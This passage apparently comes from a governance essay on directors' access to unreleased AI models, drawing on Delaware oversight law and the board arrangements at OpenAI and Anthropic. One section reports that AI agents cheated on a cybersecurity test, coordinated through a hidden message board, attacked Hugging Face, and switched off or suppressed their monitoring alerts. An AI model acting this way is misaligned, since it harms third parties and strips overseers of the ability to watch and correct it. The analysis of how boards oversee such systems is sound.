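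The Delaware Supreme Court restated the test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or if they set up such a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations". Either way they must have acted in bad faith, which requires knowing that they were not doing their job, so even gross carelessness is not enough.

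Stockholders bring these suits on the company's behalf. They normally have to ask the board to sue first, but a judge excuses them if too many directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. Most cases end at this stage. The judge assumes the specific facts in the complaint are true, so a ruling that lets a case continue doesn't mean the directors did anything wrong.

### Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, makes ice cream and little else. In 2015 its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. The company recalled all its products. A stockholder, Jack Marchand, sued the directors, and a lower court dismissed the case.

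The Delaware Supreme Court revived the lawsuit against Blue Bell's directors in June 2019. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Leo Strine (2019) reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company with one product, so the board itself had to make some effort to monitor safety. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject and no rule requiring managers to pass on bad news. Managers had received worrying inspection reports, but the board's minutes did not mention them. The directors answered that Blue Bell had to comply with food regulations and that managers briefed them on operations. Strine replied that neither fact showed the board itself had tried to oversee safety.

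The case then took almost seven years to reach trial. Blue Bell settled a separate stockholder suit for $60 million, and a federal judge ruled that two insurers did not have to cover it, according to Food Safety News' *Blue Bell's insurance carriers do not have to pay* (2022). After a special committee investigated Marchand's claims, the company took over as plaintiff for a time, then handed the case back to his estate in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* quoted a lawyer who thought this had strengthened the plaintiff's position.

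The trial, the first of a Caremark claim in Delaware's Court of Chancery, began in February 2026. William Rankin, a director and former finance chief, testified that detailed minutes of the weekly production meetings circulated widely inside the company. Nobody sent them to the outside directors, who could have requested them. The board met for 90 minutes a month, and managers spoke "at a high level". Another director, Paul Ehlert, said he trusted the managers' reports because "I personally knew the people who were reporting."

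The judge, Nathan Cook, was particularly interested in the notes of one director, Dorothy McLeod MacInerney. She had recorded many facts about the company at board meetings, but nothing about listeria or the US Army's concerns over bacteria in the ice cream it bought. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Board's Scant Listeria Notes Raise Questions* (2026) reported that Cook took this as a sign that the board had not discussed the Army's concerns before 2015. MacInerney said she remembered two such discussions but could not prove it.

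In the terms used for AI developers, the outside directors had level 1 access (reports), and management chose the reports. They had the right to ask for more, but it helped them little. They were in much the same position as the OpenAI director who felt sure she could get GPT-4 if she wanted it.

Tasting the ice cream would not have helped Blue Bell's directors either, because it takes a laboratory to find listeria. According to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026), Andy Kollman, the company's vice president of operations, testified that Blue Bell found possible contamination in 2011 and that the chief executive, Paul Kruse, stopped further testing and had the products sold. Kruse testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports. If Kollman is right, the directors most needed to know that Kruse had stopped the tests.

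The trial ended in late March. In April, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors "highly probable" but noted that their testimony had raised eyebrows in court. Cook does not appear to have published a decision by early December 2026.

### Boeing, twice

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let stockholders' claims against Boeing's directors go ahead. The complaint described a board that had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss it regularly, and left managers to decide when to report on it. After the first crash, the directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe, and it kept flying until after the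 second.

Boeing settled that November, and Ervine described the settlement as one of the largest of its kind. The company received $237.5 million and created an Aerospace Safety Committee on its board. It also agreed to have at least three directors with relevant expertise and to stop combining the jobs of chief executive and chair.

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off another Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts during a repair and never put them back. The stockholders sued again, and this time the court dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026).

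The board had changed a great deal by then. Directors discussed safety at every meeting, and the new committee met at least 23 times in two and a half years. It received reports on safety incidents, usually within about a day of the company learning of them. In terms of AI access, the directors had the equivalent of level 1 and something like level 5 (records of how the product behaves). After the blowout, some committee members also joined an inspection of the factory.

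The stockholders used the reports against the directors, with 95 pages of alleged warnings. One alleged warning was about employees who wrongly certified that they had completed manufacturing steps. Management told the board in 2023 that its efforts to fix this had not yet produced meaningful improvement. But management was visibly working on the problem, so Zurn still did not consider this a "red flag", a warning so clear that ignoring it would imply bad faith. Zurn wrote that treating every report as a warning would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty".

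Zurn also separated legal violations from business risk, the ordinary danger of a company's plans. Courts rarely hold directors liable for misjudging business risk. This matters for AI because few laws specify how capable or how easily misused a model may be. A board that releases a model with weak safeguards may make a terrible decision without breaking any law that could support a Caremark claim.

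### Section 141(e) and reliance on reports

Under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute, a director is "fully protected in relying in good faith upon the records of the corporation" and on information from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection also covers reliance on outside experts if the company chose them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the subject is within their competence.

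Section 141(e) will therefore usually protect an OpenAI director who reads the Capabilities Report and agrees to a release. Testing the model for a week first would make her better informed but give her no extra protection under that section. A director who honestly believed Altman's reported assurance about the three GPT-4 features would probably have had a defence. Toner did more than the rule requires when she asked for the paperwork.

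The protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute talk by its chief executive, who had not properly studied the price. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to protect them, writing that the statute covers "good faith, not blind, reliance". A board that approved a powerful model after one impressive demonstration might also lose protection, though the Trans Union directors were approving a sale, and courts look closely at what a board knew when it sells a company.

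### Section 220(d) and the right to inspect

Section 220(d) lets a director examine the company's books and records "for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position as a director". If the company objects, it must prove that her purpose is improper. The Court of Chancery can order access quickly and attach conditions. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster described a director's right to information as essentially unfettered and held that it generally extends to legal advice given to the board.

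However, a director has to be on the board to use the right to inspect documents. In *Dinsmore v. Tribal Ready*, a director lost his inspection claim because a stockholder had replaced the board before he sued, according to Chancery Pulse's *This Period at a Glance* (2026). A director who plans to investigate a chief executive should therefore ask for the documents before the confrontation.

No court appears to have decided whether an unreleased model is a "record". A director could argue that a model is a file on the company's computers, that Delaware allows electronic records, and that she can't judge a release properly without using the model. The company could reply that a record is information about the business, whereas a model is a product, and that a right to read Blue Bell's laboratory results would not include a right to run the laboratory. It could also point to a 2025 amendment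 that defined "books and records" as a list of mostly formal documents, such as minutes and board materials. The legislature was mainly concerned with stockholders' demands, but the company would probably argue that the list limits directors too.

The company seems to have the better argument about using a model, because section 220(d) gives a right to examine and copy, and typing prompts into a model is neither. Evaluation results, red-team transcripts and incident logs look much more like ordinary records, although the 2025 definition could make them harder to obtain too. A director relying on section 220(d) would therefore have a fair chance of getting levels 1 and 5, but a poor chance of getting levels 3 and 4 (use of a release candidate or of earlier versions). If a judge ordered access to a model, the judge could require the director to use it at the company's offices so that no copy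 left the building.

California law goes further, giving directors an "absolute right" to inspect documents of every kind and the company's physical properties. As written, the law also covers companies incorporated in other states that have their head offices in California, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. But Delaware's courts hold that Delaware law governs the internal affairs of Delaware companies. In *Juul Labs v. Grove* (2020), Laster applied that principle to stop a stockholder from using California's inspection right for stockholders. A director would probably face the same objection, and would also have to persuade a judge that a model is a document or a physical property.

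The people with the most responsibility for safety may not have these rights. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, has no seat on the PBC's board, so section 220(d) would give him a right to the nonprofit's records but not to those of the business that builds the models. Anthropic's trustees choose directors but are not directors. OpenAI's written right of access to the models, from 2025, is valuable partly because it avoids these questions.

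### Could testing make a director easier to sue?

Together, these rules encourage a board to set up a reporting system, read its reports and keep good minutes. They do not require directors to test anything. Even law firms that urge boards to take AI seriously ask for little more. Bafus, Bell and Grasso (2026), in *AI in the Boardroom*, observed that directors depend "almost entirely on management" for information, and recommended regular testing of a company's AI systems, but not by the directors themselves. They also warned that directors with their own sources of data might start second-guessing management's operational decisions.

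A cautious lawyer might even advise a director not to touch the model, because what the director finds could be used against her in court. The second Boeing case offers some support for this advice. Boeing's directors had read that the aviation regulator had opened compliance actions against the company. The stockholders argued that these actions concerned missing records of removed parts, the same kind of record that workers failed to make when they took out the door plug's bolts. But the complaint didn't show that the directors knew what the actions were about, and Zurn held that the notices were not red flags. A director who had asked to read the regulator's letters would have understood the danger better, but the stockholders would also have had a stronger case against her.

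*Brewer v. Turner* (2025), a case about Regions Bank, supports the same conclusion. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and colleagues explained that the directors knew of illegal practices and took a year and a half to end them, while the bank planned how to replace the lost revenue. The court allowed the claims to proceed because the delay suggested bad faith.

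Suppose a director finds that a release candidate will give working instructions for a nerve agent. If she tells nobody and votes for the release, her silence puts her in a worse position than a colleague who read a reassuring report and believed it. If she instead sends the transcript to the safety team, asks for an explanation and has this recorded in the minutes, she has met her duty under Caremark. Delaware's courts are lenient with directors who respond to a problem, even when the response doesn't work.

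A director who avoids the model because she suspects what she would find also takes a risk, since she is hardly relying on reports in good faith. The Blue Bell trial showed how empty notes can embarrass a director. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) recommended that boards record, at the time, how they engaged with the risks reported to them. A short log of what a director tried, what happened and whom she told would fit that advice. Fear of exposure is therefore a good reason to have a procedure for following up on test results, but it doesn't justify avoiding the tests.

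### California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

Newer AI laws come closer to addressing the problem. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover internal governance and the risks of internal use, but SB 53 does not require companies to give the board a vote on releases, its own technical staff or access to models. Developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law does not require them to send those summaries to their directors.

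The law does require one kind of report to directors. Large developers must have an anonymous channel through which employees who work on safety risks can report serious dangers or violations of the law. The company must share these reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. If such a channel had existed in 2022, McCauley might have learned of the Indian test through it instead of from a chance conversation after a board meeting. But an employee would have had to choose to report the test, and the matter would have had to be serious enough to qualify. Quarterly reports are also slow when models come out every few weeks.

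Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a director's tests reveal that a model lacks a safeguard the framework promised, she may have found a violation of law, not just a business risk. She would then have a stronger reason to act quickly, and a stockholder would have a better case against her if she did nothing.

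The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets higher expectations for how companies support their overseers. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, each company should assign oversight of the most serious risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body. The company must also ensure that everyone with such responsibilities has appropriate resources, including people, money, computing power and "access to information and knowledge".

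The Code does not specifically mention giving directors a login, and a company could plausibly claim to satisfy it with good reports and a small support staff. But the Code does include computing power for overseers, who would have little use for it if they only read reports. A board committee that wanted to run its own evaluations could cite that passage when asking for machines and engineers. Meta has refused to sign the Code, so its directors would need another argument.

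## OpenAI since 2025: a written right to the models

Under Delaware's corporation statute, an OpenAI director would have little chance of getting to use an unreleased model. OpenAI's nonprofit has had a better claim since October 2025, when the company agreed in writing to give it access to the company's models, research and staff, free of charge. The company did this to end a year of scrutiny by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The same agreements set out the powers of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The SSC has delayed releases, but there is no public sign that any member has used the new right to test a model.

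### The SSC's powers on paper

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation (PBC) run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compared that plan with the outcome, in which the nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors and keeps its authority over safety. Two attorneys general had leverage because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions.

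OpenAI had created the SSC 17 months earlier, in May 2024. Carrier Management (2024) reported that its leaders included the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and that its job was to make recommendations to the board. In September 2024 the board gave the committee powers of its own in a written resolution, which OpenAI has not published. In an update for a summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns.

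Paragraph 9 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the SSC inside the nonprofit and has it oversee safety in model development and deployment. The nonprofit and the PBC must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

It isn't clear what this approval right amounts to. The memorandum ties it to existing practice, and under the *Preparedness Framework* management made release decisions, which the board could reverse. A committee that has to approve a release beforehand is much harder to bypass than one that has to notice a bad decision and overturn it. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, has spoken of a "final review", which suggests the committee looks at major models before release. But OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its own definition of "safety and security".

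Paragraph 11 more plainly lets the SSC require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority. However, paragraph 11 mentions releases, not training runs or internal tests. The committee could argue that pausing a test is milder than halting a release, and that paragraph 9 covers development anyway. Management could reply that halting a release is the most the committee can do. This became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked another company during a test.

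Under paragraph 8, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not investors' profits, when they deal with safety and security. Not For Private Gain thought this the most important concession. It also noted that the nonprofit will receive extra shares if the value of the PBC's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which might bias the SSC towards speed.

Paragraph 10 lets the SSC's chair, who sits on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's, observe every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees. The chair also receives whatever the PBC's board regularly receives, and anything else that board gets about AI safety and security. The agreement therefore gives the chair, Carnegie Mellon University professor Kolter, some of what section 220(d) would not. But his right depends on what management tells the PBC's board. If those directors get a slide presentation, he gets the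 same one, and paragraph 10 doesn't entitle him to hear about an incident that nobody reports to them.

### Access to models under paragraph 13

Any right to hands-on testing has to come from paragraph 13. The PBC must give the nonprofit, without payment, the services and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. The examples include advanced research, intellectual property, employees, and "products and platforms, including artificial intelligence models, APIs, and related tools". (An API lets other software send requests to a model.) If the two organisations disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the view of the nonprofit's board prevails. The PBC cannot end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent.

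Even so, an individual director would find the right awkward to use, because it belongs to the nonprofit as an organisation. A director who wants a login cannot demand one from the PBC on her own authority and, on the wording of paragraph 13, neither can the SSC. She would have to persuade the nonprofit to ask, and if management refused, the nonprofit's full board would decide. Nine of that board's 11 members also sit on the PBC's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, so most of the people deciding for the nonprofit would also be directors of the PBC. They owe separate duties to each organisation and must take annual training on the difference. But if they had just heard the chief executive tell the PBC's board that a model was too sensitive to share, they would find it hard to disregard that when voting as the nonprofit's board.

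The nonprofit must also reasonably require the access, and management could argue that it doesn't because the SSC already gets thorough reports. The SSC could respond that in 2022 Nathan Labenz bypassed the safeguards in GPT-4's safety version within minutes, and OpenAI's staff could not reproduce the failure.

Management might add that the clause was never about oversight. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had three aims in the negotiations, and she put access to technology under fair treatment of the nonprofit, next to its financial stake, rather than under safety. If the nonprofit used OpenAI's models to help cure diseases, it would be using the right much as Jennings seems to have intended. That doesn't rule out oversight, because controlling the PBC is also part of the nonprofit's job, but lawyers who had safety testing in mind would probably have mentioned it.

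Paragraph 13 also doesn't name release candidates or checkpoints. It lists "artificial intelligence models" among its examples of products and platforms, which sound like things OpenAI already sells. An unreleased model fits better under "advanced research", and since the list is explicitly not exhaustive, the nonprofit has a good argument that both release candidates and checkpoints count. But access to advanced research must preserve the value of the company's intellectual property. Management could fairly use that condition to insist that a director test a checkpoint at OpenAI's offices, on a machine from which nobody can copy the model, but it would have more trouble using it to refuse her access altogether.

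On the five-level scale, the nonprofit has a good claim to level 3 (the version about to be released) and a reasonable one to level 4 (versions still in development). Its claim to level 5 (records of how models behave inside the company) is less direct because paragraph 13 does not mention incident logs, though the nonprofit could call them a resource it needs or ask the employees who keep them.

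Delaware's summary of its own agreement lists the same kinds of access but does not mention the test of reasonable need, though the underlying formal statement may well include it.

The two organisations were to settle the details in a Support and Services Agreement, which is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it provides logins for directors, whether it covers helpful-only models (versions without refusal training), or how quickly the PBC must answer a request. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 13 in September 2026, because the limited evidence available suggested that the nonprofit lacked the resources for oversight.

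A director would also struggle to enforce the promise on her own. The parties to the memorandum are the attorney general and the nonprofit, and they agreed to take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The nonprofit could presumably sue the PBC under the services agreement, but its board would first have to decide to do so.

### What the committee has done

As OpenAI describes it, the SSC is at level 1 (reports). In 2024 OpenAI wrote that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model released that year. OpenAI said the committee would keep receiving regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models and on monitoring after release, and would talk regularly with the company's safety and security staff.

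Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on May 12, 2026, is still the most informative public account of the committee's work. He said that the committee had formally requested two delays and that its questions had caused others. He added that nobody had pushed back.

Sworn testimony from the chair is good evidence that the SSC can slow a release. It is weaker evidence about the 2025 agreements, because the dates of the delays are not public and some or all of them may predate the agreements. Kolter described asking only for information or data, which is level 1. He may also have tried the models, and he surely knows how, but the quoted testimony doesn't cover it. The lack of pushback may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for a delay that seriously hurt the company.

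The SSC's members all work part-time and have no publicly known staff. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive in September. Its most prominent recruit, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, runs its grant programme on AI resilience.

The SSC may be borrowing engineers from the PBC, which paragraph 13 allows. This would be a sensible way to get help quickly, but borrowed engineers eventually return to the managers whose model they have been testing.

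Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He replied that it was "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization", and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about researchers, so his answer shouldn't be read as denying the SSC's role. But a chair who sees the nonprofit mainly as a grantmaker is unlikely to make hiring people to test models a priority.

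### Paul Christiano and the second independent seat

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who knows how to test a model, as a director. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop training on human feedback, and later worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, put him on the SSC and made him a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. He kept his government post as a senior technical adviser, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which of its models he could use or whether he would have staff.

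In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce it considerably, and he encouraged others to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC is hard to judge by that standard.

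His appointment also met a deadline. Paragraph 14 required that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one nonprofit director besides the SSC's chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. In July OpenAI had appointed two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put them on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card* accepted that Christiano's appointment satisfied the requirement, about six weeks before the deadline, and called it the bare minimum. Delaware's version requires only two directors who do not serve on the PBC's board, and Kolter and Christiano clearly qualify. California's version is slightly less clear because it refers to a "current" director, which might mean someone already on the board in 2025.

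The two people who sit only on the nonprofit's board have two of the 11 votes, too few to carry a decision about access under paragraph 13. However, the PBC's investors cannot remove them, as they can some of the PBC's directors by a two-thirds vote.

Paragraph 17 requires the PBC to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and none appears to have come out by early December. There is therefore no official account of the SSC's resources or access. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to quantify the committee's funding, staff and use of OpenAI's technology, and to explain how the committee heard about safety incidents. The memorandum doesn't require those details, so a report could omit them.

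### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them, according to Hugging Face's investigation. Most of the dates below come from Not For Private Gain, which compiled them from OpenAI's technical report, a conference talk and press coverage.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
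| May 12 | Agents that should have been isolated from one another start using a shared message board. An OpenAI team notices the board that month but does not understand its significance. |
| June 27 | OpenAI staff connect suspicious activity to the evaluation and advise that stopping it "was not required". |
| July 4 | Agents crash an internal server. OpenAI's repair wipes the message board, but within days the agents find another way to communicate. |
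| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| A weekend in July | About 700 agents attack Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack. |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it has paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and will rewrite its safety rules. |
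| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations, publish their own investigation. |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts its largest training run. |

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem for two months before the company understood it. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI maintains that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI did not notice until well after the danger was over and the FBI knew. Not For Private Gain put the delay at a week and said OpenAI found out after the public disclosure. These accounts differ on whether the warning was private or public,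 but in all of them it came from outside the company. OpenAI has acknowledged that the software that checks models' written reasoning for misbehaviour was not running on these evaluations.

It is still unknown when the SSC found out or whether it had any part in the decisions of June and July. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the company's investigation, which is the committee's first publicly known involvement. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by the time Christiano joined. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about what Kolter thought of its approach.

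No report could have alerted the committee during the attack, because nobody at OpenAI knew enough to write one. A login would not have helped much either, because the evidence was at level 5, in the message board, the June 27 decision and the July 4 crash.

With a weekly list of open incidents, with a line or two on each, the SSC could have learned about the June decision and the crash before the attack. Kolter might then have asked why the company was resuming the evaluations three days after its agents had brought down a server, though that question is easier to think of in hindsight. Staff who worked with these systems every day saw the message board and missed what it meant, and a part-time committee reading raw logs would probably have missed it too. The committee would have needed someone with the time and skill to read the logs for it.

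A simple count of incidents might have served the committee better. One OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), citing California's complaint, reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged losing control of agents during testing in more than 80 cases but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI may have found some of these cases only when it went looking after July. Even so, a committee that saw the number rising could have known something was wrong without understanding any single case.

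The records may also be incomplete. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that OpenAI discovered in the autumn that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A committee with level 5 access would therefore need to know how often the monitoring had been running, as well as what it had detected.

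It's also unclear how the company now organises the people who write the SSC's reports. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the story but added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the team still existed and that its research leaders all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody seems to dispute that different senior people now handle biological and cyber risks. The SSC may notice little difference if Jain combines their work, but otherwise its part-time members will have to do that themselves.

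### The decision to release Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the first days of September, about six weeks after it admitted responsibility for the attack. According to Сизов, the SSC had the final say on the release. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether the committee formally approved the release, asked for changes or tried the model. Kolter testified in May, so the two delays he described cannot have been a response to the summer's events.

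The committee's decision was unusually hard because OpenAI had placed Astra in its top tier for cybersecurity, Critical, and the *Preparedness Framework* contained no safeguards for models in that tier. OpenAI had planned to write them before any model got there. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the rules, but Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI still had not updated the framework when it made the designation. The company did have safeguards for Astra, such as isolated testing environments and extra monitoring, but Not For Private Gain complained that it was improvising them. If the SSC had no other standard, it had to judge for itself whether these safeguards were enough, and a committee most needs its own evidence when it has to judge without a standard.

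Outsiders also did not get all the evidence they expected. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported on September 14 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had committed to publishing assessments of dangers including loss of control and had not done so for the new models. The SSC may still have read an unpublished assessment.

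Astra also had a weakness that a few days of ordinary use would probably not have revealed. Researchers at OpenAI had found that Astra-class models were harder to monitor through their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A director might read several pages of this reasoning and find it sensible. She would need to talk to the researchers or see their comparisons with earlier models to learn that the reasoning had become a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour.

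### The letter from three dismissed researchers

Tomek Korbak was one of the people studying that problem. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed Korbak and his colleagues Wang and Balesni, the three wrote to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and another internal body, the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts.

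The researchers also defended their own conduct, denying that they were the source of a news story about model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak, the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, said he had tried to follow OpenAI's existing policies while it was still writing new ones. Jasmine Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email because IT staff had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and said she reported it within minutes. Mikita Balesni, who had worked with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. All this is the researchers' own account, and OpenAI may know facts that they left out or never heard.

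Balesni had discussed this work with board members, so at least some directors were talking to a safety researcher and not only to the executives above him. Tasha McCauley learned of the Indian test of GPT-4 through such a conversation. If staff now think they could lose their jobs over a frank conversation, the SSC will depend even more on what management sends it. The researchers had been gone for only a week when they described the fear among their colleagues, so their evidence is limited, but fear is a natural reaction to three sudden dismissals.

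The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to avoid making frontier models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for how staff may work with outside organisations. They did not ask for the SSC to have more access. On November 16, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The researchers had feared that the dismissals would end OpenAI's work with METR, but the announcement showed that they had not. It did not settle whether employees felt free to speak to the board.

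### California's lawsuit

On the same day, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the PBC and the nonprofit. He accused OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. He brought the case under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not under the memorandum he had agreed with the nonprofit a year earlier. In the complaint, Bonta quoted word for word a sentence about the risk of losing control of AI from the personal statement of Christiano, a member of OpenAI's SSC. He attributed it to "current and former employees", apparently without naming Christiano.

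OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Bonta claims that OpenAI obstructed his investigation and answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims.

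The lawsuit may eventually show when the SSC learned of the escapes. The public found out about Kolter's two formal delays because he testified in *Musk v. Altman*. If Bonta's case gets far enough, his lawyers could ask for the committee's minutes and every briefing it received between May and July. They could also ask whether anyone at the nonprofit ever requested access to a model under paragraph 13, and how the PBC responded.

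## Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: what their overseers receive

Much of what is known about OpenAI's board comes from its directors' court testimony. Directors of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have testified in a comparable case about what they knew of a frontier model, so the evidence on these companies is mostly what they chose to publish. Anthropic has published the most. It commits in its safety policy to giving its overseers plenty of written material, but the policy does not entitle them to use an unreleased model.

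### Anthropic's trust and its majority

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to have five trustees. They hold Class T shares, which pay them nothing but let them elect and remove directors. The number of board seats they control grew in stages (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

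Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

In April 2026 the trust's appointees became a majority, with four of the seven seats. The majority lasted about a month, until Jay Kreps resigned in May. His seat was still vacant on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). That left three trust appointees, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and three directors elected by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive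 could normally break a tie.

For at least four months, the trust had the right to appoint a majority of the board but had appointed only three of the six sitting directors. If those three had wanted to test a model and the other three had objected, Dario Amodei could have decided the matter. The trust could have gained its majority by filling the vacant seat.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on November 17 before selling shares to the public, describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized members". That means a majority of all seats, including empty ones.

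The trustees come from varied fields. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, Anthropic pointed to his background in law, governance and international affairs. In October 2026 the trust added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If he is right, most trustees would need a skilled helper to get much out of testing a model, as the OpenAI director would have in 2022.

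### What Anthropic sends them, and when

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is safe enough to develop or release. The officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The board and the trust do not normally vote. This is consistent with Frazier's comment to Stokel-Walker, after the company filed to go public, that he had seen no explicit mandate for such decisions to go to the board.

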